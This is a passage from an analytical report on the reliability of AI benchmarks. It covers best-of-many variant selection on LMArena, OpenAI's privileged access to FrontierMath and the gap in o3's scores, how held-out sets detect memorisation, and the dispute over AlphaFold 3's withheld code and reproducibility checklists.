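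On average, the highest of 27 such scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The company can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1420 for a model whose true score is 1400, even though every vote was honest.

Singh and colleagues calculate the standard error for closely matched models as about 347/√n, where n is the number of votes. The error is therefore 10 points with about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points with 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the highest-scoring of several equally good variants will score above its true level.

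| Equal variants tested | About 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so it makes little difference to this calculation whether Meta tested 20 or 27. A cap on private tests would have to be very low to remove the effect. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing three at a time.

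Cohere, the AI company where most of the researchers worked, tried this on the Arena by entering the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling LMArena that the two were identical. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and a gap of at least 17 points would arise by chance about one time in four.

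LMArena objected that scores with overlapping margins of error don't show a real difference. This is true, but the two copies were the same model, and the researchers' point was that a company can benefit from luck. A developer that could hide the lower score would have published 1069 and appeared above four models that scored higher than its other copy. LMArena also said that the official ranks might not have differed, since they take the margins into account. But readers see the scores as well as the ranks, and Meta's announcement had quoted a score.

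Cohere also entered two variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce such a gap only about three times in a hundred, so voters probably preferred one of the variants. In Cohere's own tests, each variant was slightly better on different benchmarks, so a developer would have had good reason to consider releasing either.

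The researchers' simulation of the gain from private testing is less reliable. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in the detailed account and an appendix. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more variants cannot reduce the gain. The lower figure agrees with the formula in their appendix if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher one may be left over from an earlier draft, since the organisers had objected to a 100-point gain in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on the original chart. Neither the abstract of the conference version nor Singh and colleagues' conference slides include a figure for the simulated gain. The simulation is weak evidence in any case, because the researchers assumed how much the variants differed rather than measuring it at Meta.

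### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it would shrink towards zero as people kept voting. This is close to the 14 points in the table above. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18 points for the same case, but it is an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain. The two sides therefore largely agree about the effect of luck.

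The two sides disagree about variants that really differ in quality. The organisers complained that the simulation treated choosing a better model as an error. In their view, one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model.

A calculation shows why this argument is good. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is again 10. The highest measured score will then be about 45 points above the variants' average. On average, about 36 of those points come from the variant being better, and about 9 from luck. Users who get this variant therefore benefit from most of the gain. A company that entered only one variant, chosen at random, would score lower on the Arena, but it would also be offering a worse model.

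However, the argument depends on the company releasing the winner.

### Why fresh votes were not enough

Voting on a model continues after its release. Suppose the best of 27 equal variants has scored 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. New votes are as likely to err in one direction as in the other, so after 2,000 more the excess falls to about 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points. After about 11,000 new votes it is 2 points. LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, but the developer still benefits from the higher score during the launch, when most reporters and customers are paying attention.

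Collecting new votes cannot correct a misleading ranking if the company releases a different version from the one tested. The experimental Maverick's true Arena score may well have been about 1417. More votes would have measured its appeal more accurately, but people who downloaded Maverick would still have received a different model, so LMArena had to test the released version separately.

LMArena's organisers have defended their ranking in general by saying that they include only the final, publicly released model and leave out internal test results, according to The Decoder. This defence does not fit Llama 4 well, because they ranked a version that was not public. LMArena blamed Meta for this in April, but it publishes the ranking and could have checked that the model was available before showing the score.

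Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address the selection of scores. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it had not released. This would help readers judge how much the top score owed to luck. If one variant had scored 1420 and the other 26 were scattered around 1400, the winner might well have been lucky. But if all 27 had scored between 1410 and 1430, the developer would have a strong family of models, and which one it chose would hardly matter.

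LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that big labs tested more because they built more. It had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the claim that LMArena had shut out smaller firms, though Meta still tested far more models than Cohere. Singh and colleagues write that Cohere had never used private testing before the study, and did not learn that others were testing several variants until it questioned LMArena in November 2024.

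LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which the existing policy had evidently not made clear.

### Who receives the questions

A company that runs its own model for the Arena also receives every question visitors put to that model, and can use the questions in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%.

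LMArena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%. The two sides disagree mostly because they define "open" differently. The researchers' smaller figure excludes models such as Llama, which anyone can download subject to certain conditions. They give those models another 29.7%, which brings the total for all open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of each copy's training examples from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. An OpenAI model judged which answers were better.

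| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. This suggests that a developer can make a model much better at the Arena's kind of question without making it better at everything. LMArena pointed out that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it cannot show that a model would gain as much from human voters on the live site. That is correct, but the results still make some gain likely. The researchers also found that 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, which would help a developer prepare. The problem differs somewhat from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath test questions, because Arena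 users keep writing new ones.

The researchers also complained that the Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. On one day in February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34% of the contests they sampled, while a model from the small firm Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The 34% figure is also weak evidence of lasting favouritism, because it came from only 100 contests on the day after GPT-4.5 launched, when the organisers would naturally want votes quickly.

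The complaint about old models is better founded. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open models and 80% of closed ones were affected. The Bradley-Terry model can rank models that have never been compared directly, but only if conditions stay similar. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but stopped appearing in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English questions, and might rank too low.

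### Conflicts of interest and new rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had 13 authors. Eight worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the others came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They disclosed that Cohere had entered several models in the Arena and that the study began because one of these models seemed to appear too rarely. This conflict of interest may have affected which problems they looked for and how they described them. For example, they called the conduct of leading companies "a new low" for AI research, which seems excessive for a practice that the Arena's organisers allowed.

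It matters less for the main findings. Anyone can repeat the best-of-27 calculation, and the researchers published the code names and the answers they used to identify each model. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of their figures but not the count of 27. It later boasted in *Celebrating Community Impact* of more than 300 tests of unreleased models, so private testing was clearly common.

LMArena announced three changes in its reply. It would state openly that all developers may test several variants, and it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would also label the new model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

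The provisional label would warn readers that a score may be partly due to luck. But a developer with ten variants would avoid the label, and could still gain about 15 points if each variant had 1,200 votes. LMArena did not adopt the researchers' two most important proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to set a fixed limit on private tests. Nor would the label have solved the problem with Llama 4, since the experimental version would eventually have received enough fresh votes to lose the label while remaining unavailable. Preventing a repeat depends on the other rules that LMArena promised to update in April, and on whether it checks that a company has released the model it ranks.

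The organisers have a larger financial interest in the Arena now than when academics ran it as a research project. LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025, a few weeks after its reply to the researchers. It raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and has since shortened its name to Arena. It sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks can be its customers. Arena therefore has a commercial reason not to offend a large developer by publishing the results of variants the developer rejected, though nobody has shown that its commercial interests have changed a score.

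## OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

Developers who entered Chatbot Arena received many of its questions as a side effect. The research group Epoch AI tried to prevent such access with FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics whose problems it did not publish. But OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions when it announced a record score in December 2024.

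### What the test asks and who paid for it

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days. A computer marks the answers, so each must be exact, often a whole number. A mathematician who later wrote problems for the hardest level recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that answers needed at least about 20 digits.

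A 20-digit answer is practically impossible to guess, but a model that had seen it in training could repeat it without doing any mathematics, so the test is worth little if the answers leak. Epoch had the problem writers sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. An Epoch contractor described these rules in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

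Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* made public its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It may see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch says it had approached several possible funders because such tests are expensive to make. A reader of the contractor's post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million.

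### The announcement and the late disclosure

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a new model it had not yet released, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described the test as "extremely difficult, well-established, held-out math problems" in a thread quoted in *o3 oh my*, by thezvi.

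OpenAI may have used "held-out" to mean that it had not trained o3 on the problems. Many readers would have understood it to mean that OpenAI did not have the problems at all, which is a much stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the developer's word.

On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" in a new version of the FrontierMath paper. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. Epoch did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

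In January 2025, the contractor complained in a post that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent." He said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

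Epoch later conceded that the contract had always allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to the mathematicians, but not why it told many of them nothing about the sponsor. This mattered to people who wanted to help the public track dangerous AI abilities but did not want to help a developer improve its models. Several commenters on the post thought some contributors would have refused the work if they had known.

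### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, just after OpenAI had released the model. o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch had not been involved in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power per question, or a different set of problems. The model had also changed, and because OpenAI had access to the answers, o3 could have been exposed to them.

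OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the model it had tested in December, and that the version available to customers had less computing power for each question, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

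ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests AI on visual puzzles, tested both versions. The December model scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. Access to FrontierMath cannot explain this drop, because the puzzles are unrelated to FrontierMath. Training may explain some of it, since OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of ARC Prize's dataset and did not train the released model on it directly. As with Llama 4, customers received a different model from the one with the advertised score, although OpenAI had announced that score months before it had a model to sell.

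Computing power probably mattered a lot. OpenAI's December chart had a darker bar at about 7% and a lighter one at 25%, and the company did not explain the difference. If the darker bar was for a single attempt with ordinary computing power, it is close to Epoch's 10% and would be the fairer number to compare with the earlier models' 2%.

OpenAI's result for a smaller model, o3-mini, was also higher than Epoch's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath at its highest setting when told to use the programming language Python, and called the figure provisional. In Epoch's April results, according to TechRepublic, o3-mini came second to a model that scored between 15% and 19%, so it scored well below 32%. OpenAI published its figure when it released o3-mini, so a change of model is less likely to explain the gap. An Epoch mathematician who had the transcripts of OpenAI's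 run described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes. This suggests that OpenAI let the model work on each problem for much longer than Epoch did.

The different set of problems can explain only part of the gap for o3. OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, and Epoch's score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 solved. If the larger set includes all of the older one, the released o3 solved at most 29 of the original 180, or 16%. That is well below 25%, and it assumes that o3 failed every newer problem, which is unlikely.

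The remaining concern is prior exposure to the problems. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" with Epoch not to train models on them. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese's statement is more reassuring than the agreement, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying twenty versions of a model on the problems and continuing with the best. One of the mathematicians who had contributed problems pointed out that outsiders cannot check either statement, and added that developers often train on test questions without noticing.

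The 10% score is mild evidence against memorisation. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised many of them would have scored higher. This applies only to the released o3, since the December model may have been trained differently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January 2025 that he believed the 25% score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. The gap between the 25% and 10% scores is unsurprising given the change of model and the extra computing power, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

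### How a held-out set works

A held-out set consists of test questions that the developer does not have. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has than on the held-out set, it may have learned the answers.

Suppose a developer has 150 of 200 equally hard problems, and its model can really solve 30% of them. Without memorisation, the model would correctly answer about 45 of the 150 and 15 of the other 50. If it has also memorised a fifth of the 150 answers, it gets those 30 right and solves 30% of the remaining 120, for a total of 66, or 44%. It still scores 30% on the other 50. But with so few problems, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so a held-out set of 50 can expose heavy memorisation but may easily miss a moderate amount.

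Epoch's first statements about its held-out set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then announced that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not what Glazer had promised. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Romer was right that Epoch's plan is a weaker safeguard, because a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them, though nobody has shown that OpenAI did so.

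Epoch has a stricter arrangement for part of Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Two of the problems are public, OpenAI has another 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the remaining 20 and their solutions. The table shows how three of OpenAI's later models did, using figures from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

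| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, best of two runs on each problem | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 (the original problems) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, whereas memorisation would produce the opposite. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the original problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

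These results are reassuring, but they would be stronger if the two groups of problems were known to be equally hard. If the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are much easier than the other 28, a model could have memorised a few answers to the 28 and still scored lower on them. Epoch could check this by splitting the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models the same way, since neither company has the problems. If those models also did about 30 points better on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain the gap in OpenAI's scores. If they did 50 points better, OpenAI's models would seem to have had some help on the 28. Neither of Epoch's posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro includes that comparison.

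Mistakes in the test add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second version, released in June 2026 after Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If more of these faulty problems were among OpenAI's 28 than among the held-out 20, that alone could have lowered the scores on the 28.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected test, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer can evidently reach the top without the access OpenAI had. But scores this high make the held-out set less useful, because a model that solves nearly every problem will do about equally well on the held-out problems and the rest.

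Testing a company's model can also reveal the test problems to that company. Epoch usually sends the questions to the company's computers, where they stay secret only if nobody looks for them. For data security, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another firm's servers. For Google's AI co-mathematician, Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

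### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch promised in its clarification that, before future contributors agreed to take part, it would tell all of them who was paying and who would see their work. It also promised to publish this information without being asked. Epoch now states on the FrontierMath results pages that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would have published the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems.

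Epoch also lists its larger donors on its website's *Support us* page. The largest recent donor is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. This funding should make it easier for Epoch to refuse a developer's terms than it was in 2024.

Under the original contract, OpenAI still has access to the older problems, while rival developers have none. Even if everyone keeps the promise not to train on these problems, rivals cannot use them to find out where their own models fail.

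Epoch set different terms for its next test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it paid for with a grant from Schmidt Sciences. The test consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions for a developer to obtain in advance. Computer programs check whether proposed answers work, and Epoch sells access to these programs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* commits Epoch to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively.

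Epoch alone owns the new test, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and OpenAI was the only company that had bought access by July 2026. Access is still valuable because a developer could have a model make thousands of attempts and use the program to check which succeed. But Epoch named the buyer this time, and OpenAI's competitors can buy the same access.

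## AlphaFold 3 and the rules on sharing code and data

Epoch AI could test o3 only after OpenAI had released the model. Many journals and conferences ask authors to share code and data when they publish, so that readers can test the results without waiting. In May 2024 *Nature* made an exception for Google DeepMind and published its paper on AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the shapes of molecules, without the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest, and DeepMind released the code that November. Outside tests have since found AlphaFold 3 about as good as or slightly better than its closest competitors, but much less reliable when a drug binds in an unfamiliar way.

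### What readers of the paper received

AlphaFold 2, the previous version, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind published its code in 2021, and many other scientists built on it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops medicines.

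In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule's atoms were, on average, less than two ten-billionths of a metre from their true positions. AlphaFold 3 did far better than the baseline, a standard program called Vina, even though Vina had the advantage of details of the correct structure that a real user would not have. By contrast, the complaint about Google's chip-design paper was that the baseline had been put at a disadvantage.

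Abramson and colleagues also trained a separate version of the model on older data, so that the test structures could not be in its training data, and published its predictions for the whole test set so that readers could check the scoring. One sentence in their methods gives the training cut-off as September 2021, but several others give September 2019. With the later cut-off, the training data would have included some of the test structures. The later date is presumably a mistake, but readers could not confirm this.

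They also could not run AlphaFold 3 freely on their own examples. DeepMind withheld the code and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It provided a free web server for non-commercial use and pseudocode, a step-by-step outline that a computer cannot run. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, each user could request ten predictions a day, a limit DeepMind soon raised to 20, and could choose small molecules only from a fixed list. A later outside test used 2,600 combinations of proteins and small molecules, which would have taken one person 260 days at ten a day. Colleagues could have pooled their accounts, but they still could not have entered a new drug molecule, and predictions for such molecules were one of the paper's main claims.

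### The protest and the reasons for the exception

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia refereed the AlphaFold 3 paper. He repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. He told *Nature*'s editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it came out. Six days after publication, he and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that *Nature* had failed to enforce its own rules. They thought the paper's level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website rather than a journal article. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

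*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She said the editors consider many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and work with authors on substitutes such as pseudocode.

DeepMind gave a different reason. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice president of research, as saying that it wanted to help scientists while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Jumper said that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity, ethics and AI safety and had concluded that the benefits far outweighed the slight added risk. Biosecurity therefore seems to have mattered less to the developers than to the journal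 defending them. Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, pointed out that when DeepMind was worried about misuse of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, it released the code and withheld only part of the model.

*Nature* made a better argument in an editorial on 22 May. Private companies now pay for most of the world's research but don't submit much of it to journals, so the editors wanted to work with them and get some of it peer-reviewed. DeepMind could have put AlphaFold 3 on its website with a few pages of description. The critics replied that this created a double standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who was rebuilding the system, said that *Nature* expected code from academics but not from a company. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

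Neither the commercial reason nor the biosecurity one explains why Dunbrack could not see the code. Referees already read manuscripts in confidence. DeepMind could have let him run the program on a computer it controlled, without giving competitors or terrorists access to it. *Nature* could have required this and still published the paper without open code.

### An earlier dispute over breast screening

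*Nature* had faced the same complaint over a study it published in January 2020 of a Google system that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images. On American scans, the system's rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than that of the original doctors, and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 points lower. The researchers did not release the code because it depended on Google's internal software and equipment.

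That October the journal published an objection by Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the University of Toronto and colleagues. They argued that the missing code and incomplete description of the methods undermined the study's scientific value, because other researchers could not tell exactly how Google had trained the system. The Google team answered that it had no right to share the hospitals' scans, though researchers could apply for access to the British ones. It said that much of its software was built from parts that were already public, and it published further details of the training.

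The point about patients' data is good, since the women had not agreed to let anyone download their scans. Dependence on internal software is a weaker excuse. Even if code won't run elsewhere, readers can see what the researchers did and might spot a mistake in how they prepared the data. The dispute evidently did not settle the matter for *Nature*, and Haibe-Kains was among the scientists who signed the AlphaFold 3 letter in 2024.

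### The release and the independent rebuilds

Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced on 11 November that the code and weights were available for academic use, as DeepMind had promised. *Nature* attached an addendum by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) to the paper later that month. The table shows how access has changed.

| Date | Code | Weights | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Pseudocode only | Withheld | 10 predictions a day, then 20; fixed list of small molecules |
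| November 2024 | Code for running the model, under a non-commercial licence | On request, for non-commercial organisations | Still non-commercial |
| By June 2026 | The same kind of code, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use | On request, as before | Still a limited set of molecules |

DeepMind has not released the code it used to train AlphaFold 3. It grants access to the weights "at Google DeepMind’s sole discretion", according to *AlphaFold 3*, its page accompanying the code. In theory it could refuse a critic, although researchers who published unflattering results have evidently been able to run the model. Drug companies cannot use the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists universities, non-profit groups, journalists and government bodies among those who can.

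By then other developers had built their own versions from the published description. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, and a team led from MIT released Boltz-1 in November. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues write in *Boltz-1* that they first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from its supplementary notes and then changed several parts. They warned that some of the apparent differences between the two models might come from mistakes in DeepMind's description. Training Boltz-1 took about a quarter of the computing power used to train AlphaFold 3, and the team released everything, including the training code, under a licence that lets anyone use it.

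In the team's tests the three systems performed about equally well. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on some measures, but the differences in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were within the margin of error. This supports the original paper. DeepMind's description was good enough for skilled outsiders to build a system of similar quality, and an accuracy that several groups can reach independently is unlikely to come from a mistake or a lucky choice of test. But the critics were right that building such a system would take months, and few university groups could have afforded it. AlphaFold 3's claimed lead in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets has also held up. According to a summary in the review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, it was the best system in an outside comparison, with 47.9% correct.

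The rebuilds could not show how well AlphaFold 3 performs on unfamiliar molecules, because they share its design and most of its training data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,600 structures published after the training data ended. They ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth system, Protenix, and measured how closely each structure resembled something in the training data. AlphaFold 3 was again slightly ahead, but all four did well mainly when the training data contained a similar small molecule in a similar position in a similar protein. The researchers concluded that the systems "largely memorize" such positions.

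This contradicts one of the paper's broader claims, that AlphaFold 3 showed "strong coverage and generalization" for every kind of interaction it covered. Abramson and colleagues had disclosed that they did not remove proteins resembling the training data from their test of 428 pairs. For some of their other tests they filtered out similar proteins and molecules, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that the usual filters miss many close matches. The published accuracy may well be correct for those 428 pairs, but a chemist designing a new kind of drug should expect lower accuracy, and could not have learned this from the server.

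Users have also found chemical errors. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that can act differently in the body, and Abramson and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 3 predicted the wrong form in 4.4% of their benchmark. In February 2026 Goddard and Croll, of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that AlphaFold 3 and two open systems often predicted shapes that did not match the chemistry of the small molecule they had been given. More than half of the molecules had errors. This count included wrong chemical bonds as well as wrong forms, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a user who knew only DeepMind's 4.4% figure would not have expected so many errors.

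### What conferences and journals ask for

*Nature* decides on exceptions case by case. The large AI conferences, where company labs publish much more often, rely on a questionnaire. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 under Joelle Pineau, who worked at McGill University and Facebook's AI lab and later co-signed the breast-screening objection. The expanded 2025 version has 16 questions. Authors answer each with yes, no or not applicable and give a short reason. The first eight questions concern the evidence, and the table applies them to the hypothetical medical chatbot.

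| Question | What the chatbot's developers would have to consider |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Does the abstract match the results? "Better than doctors" would need a comparison with doctors. |
| 2. Limitations | Do they admit, for example, that every test question was in English? |
| 3. Theory | Do they state the assumptions behind any theorem and prove it in full? This would probably not apply. |
| 4. Reproducibility | Do they describe the experiment well enough for others to repeat or verify the main result? |
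| 5. Data and code | Can others download the patients' questions and the code, with instructions for running them? |
| 6. Settings | How did they separate training questions from test questions, and how did they choose the model's settings? |
| 7. Statistical significance | Do they give margins of error and explain what these measure? |
| 8. Computing power | What machines did they use, for how long, and did they also run experiments that they left out? |

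The other eight cover whether the authors followed the conference's code of ethics, discussed effects on society, guarded against misuse, respected the licences of other people's data and software, documented any new data or models, treated paid participants fairly, obtained ethics board approval where necessary, and disclosed any important use of language models in the research.

Question 8 is unusually relevant to selective reporting. A developer that tested 27 versions of a model and published results for only one would have to say whether the whole project used more computing power than the published experiments, but not how the other 26 versions scored.

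After NeurIPS introduced the checklist, the share of accepted papers that came with code by the final deadline rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The checklist doesn't explain the whole rise, because NeurIPS also adopted a policy that year that expected code from accepted papers, and sharing was already becoming more common. The organisers' report also shows how loosely authors can interpret the questions. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results.

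Before the change, some people worried that company researchers couldn't take part because their code contained trade secrets or relied on internal software. Pineau and colleagues found that many of them submitted code, and that most had done so by the final deadline. NeurIPS also accepted a larger share of papers from company authors than from academics. These results weaken the argument that companies cannot comply, but they don't show that companies share their most valuable work, because a company can choose not to submit a paper whose code it wants to keep secret.

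The rules remain mild. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to it. ICML, another large AI conference, has encouraged authors to submit code since 2019 and lets reviewers consider it. *Nature* has the strictest wording, asking authors to make data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", but its editors can waive this, as they did for AlphaFold 3.

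### How often published code works

Shared code is useful only if it runs and reproduces the published result. The table shows four attempts to measure how often outsiders can repeat published work.

| Study | What the researchers tried to repeat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raff, 2019 | 255 machine-learning papers, by writing new code from the description alone | 63.5% succeeded |
| Gundersen and colleagues, 2024 | 30 highly cited AI studies, with the original code and data where available | Of the 22 they could attempt, 6 succeeded fully and 5 in part |
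| Samuel and Mietchen, 2024 | 10,388 notebooks (files that combine code and results) from biomedical papers | 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave identical results |
| Angermeir and colleagues, 2025 | 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and had shared materials | Only 5 were fit to repeat: 2 succeeded in part and none fully |

Gundersen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for asking authors to share code. They reproduced, at least in part, 6 of the 7 studies that came with both code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 that came with data only (33%). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 16, and authors who share their code may also be more careful in general, which could explain part of it. The researchers found that even untidy or incomplete code helped, which suggests that a conference gains more by getting authors to release what they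 have than by demanding good documentation.

The success rate for notebooks was much lower partly because Samuel and Mietchen ran them automatically. A person might have fixed a missing file or an outdated program in a few minutes. Raff worked by hand and often asked the authors for help. He usually succeeded when they answered and almost always failed when they didn't. This reliance on authors' replies is a particular problem with company papers if a researcher needs a lawyer's permission to reply or has moved to a competitor.

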